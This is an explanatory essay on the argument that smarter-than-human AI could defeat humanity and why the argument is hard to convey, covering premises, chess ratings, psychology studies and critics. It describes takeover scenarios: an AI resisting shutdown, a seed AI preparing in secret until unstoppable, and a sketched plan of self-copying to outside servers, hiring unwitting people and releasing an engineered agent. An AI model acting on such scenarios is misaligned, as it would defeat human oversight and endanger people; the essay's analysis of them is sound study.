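# Why Smarter-than-Human Intelligence May Be Dangerous, and Why the Point Is Hard to Convey

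## The claim, its terms and its history

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence rests on the claim that if people build a mind far more capable than their own, and its goals conflict with theirs, they will lose. Proponents usually explain this by analogy. They compare humanity to a beginner playing a chess master, or to lions, which are stronger and faster than humans but now live mostly where humans let them.

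The claim is narrower than "AI is dangerous". A program can do great harm without being very clever. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch imagined a system built only to maximise investment returns that starts a war to profit from bets it has already placed. A government or a criminal could also misuse a perfectly obedient AI. These dangers exist whether or not the claim about smarter minds is true.

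### Three premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. AI can become much more capable than people.
2. The aims of such an AI may conflict with people's aims.
3. In such a conflict the more capable side wins, and people cannot overrule it.

Together they lead to the conclusion that people could permanently lose control of their future. The conclusion depends on every one of them. A superhuman AI whose goals match people's poses no threat of this kind, and ordinary law enforcement could deal with a hostile AI that people can overpower.

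Critics have disputed each premise separately. The computer scientist Stuart Russell collected and answered their objections in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). A report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, disputed premise 1 by calling superhuman robots probably impossible, though Russell complained that it gave no argument. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, disputed premise 2 because he saw no reason for machines to have an instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Against premise 3, AI researchers most often told Russell that "we can always just switch it off."

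Russell uses the same reasoning to answer LeCun and the suggestion that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. A machine with almost any objective has a reason to keep running, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. A superintelligent machine would foresee an attempt to switch it off and take steps beforehand to prevent it. Russell says people can no more "just" switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by just putting stones on the right squares.

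The comparison with Go correctly shows that knowing what a win would look like is different from being able to bring one about. But Go players start with an empty board and equal powers, whereas people already control the power stations, the buildings and the law. A machine might foresee that someone will switch it off and still have no means of stopping them. In his reply, Russell infers from the machine's foresight that it would have the means, but he gives no argument for that step. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about what could justify it.

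An older version of the argument does not require the machine to be smarter than anyone. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that speed alone can defeat control. A car may hit a wall before the driver can react and brake. Similarly, a machine may work through its data faster than its operators can follow, so that even with a working switch they learn only "too late, when to turn it off." However, the argument gives no reason to think that the loss of control would last.

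The analogies bear mainly on premise 3. The rules of chess put the two sides in conflict, so a master's win over a beginner does not show whether a machine's aims will conflict with those of its makers. Animal comparisons have the same limitation. Russell's "gorilla problem", that the fate of gorillas now depends on a smarter species, is about what follows once aims diverge. Animal comparisons also lend some support to premise 1, since they show how widely minds can differ in ability, but they do not show whether engineers can build a mind above the human level.

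Some invented figures show the limit. Suppose a person gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8, premise 2 (if 1 holds) 0.5, and premise 3 (if both hold) 0.5. The product is 0.2. If a chess analogy raises the last figure to 0.9, the product rises to 0.36. But if the person instead gives premise 2 only 0.05, the product is 0.04 even when they accept premise 3 completely, so a better chess analogy cannot raise it further.

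The case for premise 2 comes instead from how machines get their aims. Researchers call an AI *misaligned* when it pursues aims that conflict with what its makers or users want. Wiener had already described how that could happen without anyone intending it. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He therefore advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire.

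Russell cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, in reply to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right goals for itself. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it would, but replies that a machine can know that people mind something without minding it itself. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it supports the "may" in premise 2. Estimating the likelihood requires evidence about how real systems turn out.

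### What intelligence means in the argument

In this debate, *intelligence* means skill at predicting what will happen and at achieving aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide it in nearly the same way, into prediction and steering, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commuter who expects heavy traffic at five is predicting, and she is steering when she picks a road that still gets her home by six. The *capability gap* between two agents is how much better one is than the other at achieving its aims, either in a single domain such as chess or in general.

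This meaning of "intelligence" is broader than the everyday one, which suggests exams and mathematics. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, warns against picturing an AI as a nerdy human who is brilliant with technology but hopeless with people. Persuasion is also a skill, and a general enough mind could learn it. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in a 2007 essay, mocking people who talk as if charisma came from the kidneys rather than the brain.

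If intelligence is defined so broadly that it simply means success at getting what one wants, then "the more intelligent side wins" is true by definition and uninformative. For premise 3 to have content, intelligence has to mean what an agent can do with given resources across many situations. The open question is then how far extra skill can make up for having less money, fewer people, no army or a late start.

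The definition leaves out consciousness. Koch asks whether feeling anything would change how an AI acts. Nobody knows, but none of the three premises depends on the answer. AlphaGo won its matches without anyone having to establish whether it felt anything. The argument doesn't require malice either, and the bottle factory example involves none toward the owner.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, raised a different objection. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's standard, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this has not protected chimpanzees from humans. Russell's reply accepts that intelligence has no single scale, and his example shows that one side can dominate without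 leading on every dimension. It does not settle which dimensions matter or how large a lead in them is enough.

### Superintelligence, and a second use of the word

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its standard meaning, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine that far outplays every human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom also distinguished several ways to qualify, which Koch illustrates with Einstein. A mind might be better in quality, as Einstein's was compared with that of a person with a severe intellectual disability. It might be a team of Einsteins working together. Or it might only be faster, arriving at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about spacetime, where Einstein took a decade.

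In the United States the word now also has an official use, which blurs Bostrom's meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, reports and websites. According to *What’s In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. It therefore covers ordinary recommendation systems as well as the most advanced models. The order also asks for a proposed new definition within 60 days, according to the full text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according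 to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). In the argument about smarter-than-human minds, the word keeps Bostrom's meaning, under which most AI is not superintelligent.

### Putting a number on a gap in skill

Nobody has a scale for intelligence in general, but chess players have had one for their game for decades. The *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. If the weaker player is *d* points behind, the formula for that player's expected score per game is

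expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Gap in points | Weaker player's expected score | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.40 | about 40 points from 100 games |
| 400 | 0.09 | about 9 points from 100 games |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | about 1 point from 317 games |

Every 400 points of rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400, 100 to 1 at 800, and about 316 to 1 at 1,000. The weaker player's expected score is still substantial when the gap is modest, but it approaches zero as the gap grows, without ever reaching it.

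An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is different from the chance of winning. A score of 0.40 could come from 40 wins and 60 losses, or from 80 draws, 20 losses and no wins. The bottom row is less reliable than the top one because players 1,000 points apart seldom meet, so the figure is largely an extrapolation. The formula also assumes that both sides begin with the same pieces, which is rarely true of conflicts outside chess.

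### From Butler to the present

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that people were "creating our own successors" and would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to machines had already begun.

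In a 1951 BBC talk, Alan Turing said that people do not worry about being superseded by "the pig or the rat" because that would take millions of years. Thinking machines, he said, would probably come within a thousand years if they came at all. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

Wiener, who had seen learning machines beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of training, wrote much more plainly about conflict over aims. He compared the coming problem to that of a Roman with a clever Greek slave, since complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the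 result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. In blog essays from 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky recast intelligence as the power to steer the future. Bostrom made the argument at book length in 2014, and in 2019 Russell traced the danger to building machines around fixed objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares went furthest, arguing in 2025 that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

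As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fall short of Bostrom's standard, which is to greatly outperform people in virtually every domain.

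## Why the claim is hard to explain

Nobody has yet met a mind that fits Bostrom's definition, so anyone who describes one has to extrapolate from minds they know. Proponents of premise 3 have blamed their difficulty in explaining it on the nature of superior skill, the listener's ability, bad films and the way fear works. Sceptics say the problem is the claim itself. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, and some have better evidence than others.

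### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of this opens *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. Another entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, gives Yudkowsky's phrasing of the general rule, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know what such a character would think of, the author would have to think of it too. A novelist can partly get around this, because she already knows who committed the crime and can spend a month on a deduction that her detective makes in a second, but she still has to be able to think of every idea in the book.

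A weaker chess player can be very confident that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, will win, but cannot predict its every move. Anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn, but knows that they will get there.

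This can look like a contradiction, since the moves produce the result. *Vingean uncertainty* addresses this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose a novice looks at a position with 20 legal moves and, having no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the novice expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

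Suppose only 5 of the 20 moves at each turn avoid serious damage. RandomBlue would then get through ten turns unharmed about once in a million games. Deep Blue's moves look just as random to the novice, but they are nearly always among those five. So when Deep Blue makes a move that surprises the novice, the novice has probably missed something, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

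People can still say some things about minds smarter than their own, despite Vinge's problem. For example, someone who dug up an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

Being unable to foresee an agent's moves is no reason by itself to expect it to succeed. One also has to know that a winning route exists and that the agent is good enough to find it. The novice knows Deep Blue's record and knows that it is trying to win. The passenger knows that the friend has a car and that a road leads to the airport. Without the road, the best driver in the world would not get there. In noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could only draw against most adults, because they know how to avoid losing. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for domains that simple and closed. The outside world is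 neither, so people should expect surprises from a smarter agent there, but no table of ratings shows whether those surprises would lead to a win.

### A named plan or an unnamed one

A listener who hears that a superintelligence would win usually asks how, and both of the available answers go badly.

Describing a specific plan makes the danger easier to picture, but each added detail gives the listener another thing to doubt and another place to block the plan. For example, a plan might have five steps: the AI copies itself to outside computers, earns money, hires people who don't know whom they are working for, gets a laboratory to make something dangerous, and releases it. If each step has a 70% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

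Specific plans also tend to sound like film plots. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski jokes about this in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site, Idle Words, that has the same title as Bostrom's book. He quotes Bostrom's scenario, in which tiny factories all over the globe produce nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles, and calls it "kind of freaky."

The explainer can also decline to name a plan and say that the machine would think of something, but that sounds like magic. Although its writer takes the danger seriously, the LessWrong post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* complains about this kind of talk, in which the machine outmanoeuvres every idea people have and the future after that is "unfathomable".

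The 17% may be a fair estimate of that one plan's chance of success, but it is not the AI's chance of winning, because a capable agent does not have to stick to a failing plan. If the AI gets one independent second try at each step, its chance per step rises from 70% to 91%, and the whole plan's chance rises to about 62%. If it instead has ten independent plans, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 84%.

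These sums depend heavily on the assumption that the plans are independent. One suspicious laboratory order might alert the police and end every version of the plan at once, and a single precaution, such as keeping the machine off the internet, might block eight plans out of ten. So the 17% is probably too low, but by how much depends on how many attempts the AI gets before people notice, and that number can't be calculated this way.

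Saying only that an AI "would think of something" also does not help governments decide what to guard against. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that details matter because even mildly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. For example, a government would watch data centres if it feared an AI escaping onto rented servers, but laboratories if it feared an engineered virus.

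### Whether people can see skill above their own

Yudkowsky also partly blames the listener, in a long comic story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, who plays at the chess club of Skewers, Washington, places himself in the "top tier", above which he thinks no player can really be better than another. He has stopped playing Mr. Neumann, who used to beat him. When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits the town and offers everyone a game, Humman puts his own chances at forty-sixty.

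A young woman called Tessa looks up the ratings. An International Master has 2400 points or more, so Humman would need a rating of about 2330 to have a 40% chance against one, which he does not have. She then offers him three-to-one odds. If he really had a 40% chance, a $100 bet would gain him $60 on average, but he declines.

Assi plays chess against three people at once while editing an essay on his laptop, and goes easy on Humman so that the game will last long enough to teach him something. Humman doesn't notice he is losing until he loses his last rook, so he puts his defeat down to luck and even suggests that he and Assi compete as a team. He grants only that Assi is faster, which he could see for himself. He cannot imagine Assi making better moves, which he says would require "some sort of miracle move" that he didn't know was possible. When Tessa brings up a book about superintelligent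 AI, Humman argues for much the same reasons that nothing can be truly smarter than a human.

Humman's miracle move shows the problem of the unnamed plan from the listener's side. He cannot think of the better move, so he takes talk of one to be talk of magic. But Yudkowsky also gives Humman objections that serious critics make, such as Kevin Kelly's point that intelligence is not a single dimension. Humman defends these objections foolishly, which does not refute them. The reader also knows from the start that Assi is the better player because he has a rating, and nobody has rated a superintelligence. And because Humman is invented, the story cannot show how often real people make his mistake.

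Real chess players are a much milder case. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin et al., 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated tournament players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, they believed their true strength was 89 Elo points above their ratings. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were about right.

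The players' bias is therefore in the same direction as in the story, but their average error is far smaller than Humman's. A player 400 points weaker than an opponent should expect to score 9%. If he overrates himself by 89 points, he will expect 14%, still far below 40%. These players can correct their self-estimates against a public rating after every tournament, while people who wonder about superintelligence have nothing like it. A little knowledge may also be worse than none. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a 2018 study by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, who found that complete beginners avoid overconfidence but acquire a striking amount of it after a little experience.

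Without ratings, people have to judge the work itself. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that judging work takes the same skill as doing it. They gave 84 Cornell students a grammar test and, some weeks later, brought back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each graded five other students' tests, which covered the range of scores, and then looked at their own again.

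The grades the weak students gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the strong students (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Seeing better work did not correct the weak students' view of themselves. They had placed their own tests at about the 61st percentile and now placed them at the 65th, a change small enough to be chance, when their real place was the 10th. The strong students had underrated themselves, and moved from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their true place at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning recalled the psychologist Richard Nisbett's remark about his colleague Amos Tversky, that the sooner you realised Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be.

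In another of their experiments, a lesson of about ten minutes helped the weakest quarter of students on a logic test judge their own scores more accurately. Before the lesson they thought they had solved an average of 5.3 problems out of ten, and afterwards they lowered that estimate to 1.0. The true average was 0.3. No short lesson can bring an audience up to the level of a superintelligence.

Other researchers have since criticized the best-known finding of this work, the inflated self-ratings. Much of the pattern would appear even if weak and strong students judged themselves equally badly. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, those at the 12th would overrate themselves by 53 points and those at the 88th would underrate themselves by 23. Luck adds to the pattern, because the lowest scorers on any test include some people who were having a bad day. *A Statistical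 Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) also accounts for the pattern statistically.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 people solve 90 reasoning puzzles and rate their confidence after each. Poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones, and poor self-insight did not cause their overestimates. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the classic Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, reached a conclusion closer to the original view. They repeated the experiments with about 4,000 people in each of two studies and compared two mathematical models. The model in which weak performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right fit the data better.

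This dispute is about how people rate themselves, but the relevant question for superintelligence is how well people rate someone more capable than themselves. The statistical criticism does not apply to the result on grading other people's tests. That result is limited evidence, though, because it comes from 36 students, and a correlation of 0.37 means that even the weak graders could partly tell good work from bad.

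Recognising an abler opponent also does little to help someone who doesn't know how to respond. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question puzzle test and split each session into an upper and a lower half by score. The students then played ten rounds of a guessing game in groups of three, knowing which half the other two came from. In each round, everyone picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to 70% of the average won $6. Someone who expects an average of 50 aims for 35. If the others do the same, the target drops to about 25, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. A player's best guess therefore depends on how many steps of the reasoning the others will take.

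Gill and Prowse used a statistical model to estimate how many of these steps the players were taking. Upper-half players took more steps when their opponents were more able. Lower-half players, on average, did not adjust. In mixed groups, lower-half players each earned $7.75 less than they would have with the best available strategy, compared with $5.75 less when the whole group came from the lower half. Upper-half players fell short by about $4.60 whether or not their group was mixed.

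This is closer to the situation proponents describe than the grammar tests are. The lower-half players received the warning, but it did not change how they played. But the gap between the two halves of a student sample is tiny compared with the gap between humans and AI that the argument concerns.

Limited ability poorly explains why people reject the claim. If it were the main cause, the most able people would agree with one another, and they do not. Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks know far more about AI than most people who accept the argument. Cegłowski finds many believers "freakishly smart", and wonders whether very smart people are especially vulnerable to the idea. Telling doubters that they are not bright enough to see the point is also too convenient, since any claim, true or false, could be defended that way.

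### A short scale and the wrong pictures

Perhaps people at every level of ability are working from bad examples. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky complained that the everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He argued that the two are almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. Someone with the short scale in mind hears "smarter than Einstein" and pictures a slightly more impressive professor. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa gives a reason to think the scale continues well past Einstein. A human brain has to fit through a woman's hips at birth and run on about twenty watts, and a machine the size of a large building would have neither limit.

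This removes one reason for thinking that Einstein is near the top, but it does not show how much higher the scale goes or what a given distance along it means. Unlike chess ratings, the longer scale is not calculated from counted results. The village idiot is next to Einstein in brain anatomy but next to the mouse in contributions to physics, so his position depends on what is measured.

Films also give people the wrong idea of intelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book. They complain that screenwriters signal a brilliant mind with a British accent, a fancy vocabulary or failure in romance, and seldom with plans that work. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI named Ultron decides to bring about peace by exterminating everyone. It attaches rockets to a city, lifts the city into the sky to drop it like a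 meteor, and guards it with flying robots that the heroes can fight hand to hand. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options. It produced a long list, including engineering a virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent checks the board again for something he has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to give a superintelligence at least that much respect, and to assume that it can see any flaw in its plan that a human can see.

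Their diagnosis fits a common conversation in which someone proposes to defeat a superintelligence with a trick that an ordinary human enemy would anticipate. Such tricks work on film villains like Ultron because the heroes have to win. Setting those villains aside removes a bad reason for feeling safe, but it doesn't show that we are in danger, because dropping a bad plan helps a smart enemy only if there is a good plan to be found.

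### Agreeing without feeling it

Some people accept the argument and still feel very little. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris said in 2017 that he was "freaked out by my inability to marshal the appropriate emotional response" to AI. A LessWrong post on making superintelligence concrete quotes him, and its writer has the same trouble. The post compares the usual arguments to an odourless gas. Gas companies add a smell so that people will notice a leak, and the writer asks for an account of superintelligence that makes the danger just as noticeable and frightens a reader as much as being in an enclosure with a lion.

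Two of Yudkowsky's usual illustrations fail this test. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human, and the stock market prices shares better than almost any individual could, so people have learned to defer to both. The writer finds both examples too narrow. The step from either to something that good at everything seems "laughably unrealistic", and a listener can just as easily class a chess engine with pocket calculators. The examples also leave out the possibility that a system will act outside its usual domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it will not knock the board over.

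The writer does find misuse frightening, for instance a tyrant who polices the public with drones. But somebody still controls the machines in that scenario, and it suggests that the good side should hurry to build them first.

One reader tried to help by recommending a Yudkowsky story in which humans are faster and cleverer than some aliens, and the aliens are in trouble. The writer had watched an animated version and found it helpful, but then forgot about it. Another reader suggested imagining a dead planet with no record of anyone who had lived there. The writer could already imagine that, but replied that it left out what had killed the planet. Someone else was happy to keep some intellectual distance because the alternative was being depressed.

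Harris's remark and the post are only two people's reports, but they are enough to show that a person can believe in a danger without feeling afraid. An unworried listener may therefore have understood the argument. Nor is fear good evidence that the claim is true. The smell of gas is a useful warning because it comes only with gas, whereas a good horror story about AI would be just as frightening if the claim were false. Cegłowski remembers driving home through the Vermont woods after late-night radio shows about UFOs, convinced that one was about to abduct him, and says that AI scenarios give him the same feeling. Surveys can measure whether vivid explanations persuade people, but they can't establish whether people should be persuaded.

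### Whether there is a clear claim to explain

Sceptics say the claim is too vague to explain or test. Cegłowski points out that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, understanding of people, command of language or accurate prediction, depending on who is using the term. He argues that because nobody can define it except by pointing at humans, nobody knows whether it is a quantity that could keep increasing in a machine. He adds that human intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might be crippled by despair.

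In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the lack of evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The chapter on why AI would have dangerous motives contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and colleagues want predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the same book, complains of "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

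The charge is strongest when a proponent keeps answering "but AI is different". If a sceptic says that earlier technologies took decades to change the world, the proponent replies that none of them could think. If the sceptic says that laboratory work, factories and laws slow down even clever people, the proponent replies that a sufficiently clever machine would find a way round them. If the sceptic points to the good behaviour of present models, the proponent replies that they are not superintelligent. Each reply could be correct, but if the imagined machine can always differ from a precedent in whatever way the proponent needs, no precedent can count against the claim. The sceptic can add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with archives to consult, so a forecast from reasoning alone about a machine that does not exist deserves little confidence.

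People can make precise predictions about a skill without knowing what it consists of, which answers part of Cegłowski's complaint. Tessa tells Humman that an Elo score does not stand for a little engine inside a player's head. Ratings work because results are mostly consistent, so if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carol, Ann will usually beat Carol. "The player with the much higher rating will win" is a clear prediction that a few games could refute. But no one has a comparable measure of the ability to get one's way in the world, so the complaint still holds against the general claim.

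Barnett and colleagues mostly attack premise 2, that AI will have aims unlike those of its makers. Premise 3 implies two predictions that people can test on weaker agents, and either could turn out to be false. If the premise is right, a bigger advantage in skill should make up for a bigger shortfall in resources, in messy contests as well as in chess. More capable AI systems should also more often reach their goals in ways their overseers hadn't thought to block.

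Nobody can safely test the full claim in the same way, because confirming it would mean causing the catastrophe. One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. Cegłowski's own talk opens with a case that supports that objection. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos could not find out by experiment, so they did the calculations and found a satisfactory margin of safety. As Cegłowski says, they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has laws like that for superintelligence, which counts against confident predictions of either safety or doom.

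Proponents can still say in advance what would make them less worried, which would answer the charge that no precedent could ever count against the claim. One example would be AI systems that plan far better than people but keep losing to them in open-ended contests where the people have only modestly more resources.

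## The view that a large enough gap in ability decides the outcome

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom, the best-known defenders of premise 3, think that a lead in ability can make up for a shortage of other things, and that a big enough lead can make up for almost any shortage. None of them thinks that the cleverer side wins every contest. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with chess. Magnus Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people, and the weaker his opponent, the more pieces he would have to give up to make the game even. Odds games against chess engines measure how many pieces a given lead in skill can make up for.

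In Bostrom's version, six abilities would matter most to an AI trying to take control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, they are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom calls one of these a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of global civilisation combined. In his story, researchers build a "seed" AI, which improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, calls this the "standard" argument. An AI that could out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone else put together would be hard to beat, but people dispute whether better thinking would give it those abilities.

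MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the public case made by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argues without reservation that a large enough gap in ability decides the outcome. The chess program Stockfish vastly outmatches people, and MIRI expects AI to outmatch them just as badly in the wider world once it is "able to play that game at all". MIRI also quotes Russell, who asked an audience to imagine the world as a larger chess board on which machines make better moves than people do.

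### Mistakes an observer cannot predict

A man who loves Super Mario Bros. decides to buy Nintendo shares at $14.81. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the people selling to him have heard of Mario too, and would rather have the $14.81. If nobody in finance had heard of the game and the shares cost a dollar, the first fund to find out would buy them and push the price up until the information was no longer profitable. Traders compete by milliseconds to do this, so the price adjusts long before an amateur can buy. The price may still turn out to be badly wrong, but he cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

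Economists call such a price efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred "inexploitable", because the word "efficient" starts arguments about whether markets are wise or fair. They extend the idea to any two agents and call it *relative efficiency*. One agent is efficient relative to another if it is so much better that the other cannot predict any of its mistakes, though it may still make some.

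When the mistakes are errors of belief, the term is *epistemic* efficiency. Suppose aliens with thousands of years more science than ours visit the Earth. They could not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But it would be foolish to predict that their figure will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light and the aliens will forget that. Anyone who can think of the correction should expect the aliens to have made it already. If *A* is the aliens' estimate, *N* the true number and *K* everything the human observer knows, the aliens are epistemically efficient relative to the observer when

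E[*A* − *N* | *K*] = 0

The observer should expect the aliens' average error to be zero. Their estimate might easily be off by 30%, but if the observer thinks it is exactly as likely to be 30% too high as 30% too low, the observer cannot improve it by moving it either way.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if its strategy serves the agent's own preferences at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. This is why a sensible opponent checks the board again after Carlsen makes an odd move. If he moves a knight when a bishop move looked better, he has presumably considered the bishop move too, so either it has a flaw or the knight move is stronger than it looks.

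Arbital applies the same reasoning to forecasts about AI. Someone might predict that a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will follow a certain plan. If a listener needs only five minutes to think of a plan that would make more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong.

This kind of deference only makes sense when the gap is very large. A player who is moderately better than his opponent will usually win, but he will sometimes blunder, and his opponent will correctly recognize the mistake. Efficiency is also relative to the observer. Carlsen may make losing moves against Stockfish, but an ordinary spectator should not expect to find better ones unaided. Even stock prices are sometimes wrong, and some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made good money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would affect them. Companies make mistakes much more often. Arbital notes that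 a company's share price often jumps when the company drops a policy that outsiders had known for years was a mistake.

A side can also dominate without being efficient. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can do nothing useful, while Black can safely move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until play nears fifty moves without progress, the point at which the rules end the game. Yet Stockfish is rated about 3700, against a human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, a human at that record rating would score about one point in a hundred games against it.

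Go offers a more encouraging example. Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his 2016 match against AlphaGo but won the fourth, which surprised Yudkowsky. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat. He added that the window might be wider than he had thought. If a superintelligence had weaknesses of this kind, people might occasionally beat it. Whether an occasional win would help depends on whether people could try again after a loss, as Lee could.

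One commenter on Arbital's page objects that relative efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none. An AI could be dangerous and still make mistakes that any graduate could spot. The person who replied concedes that people often assume more efficiency than their conclusion needs, but defends the idea as a short answer to anyone who imagines a highly intelligent machine following a stupid plan.

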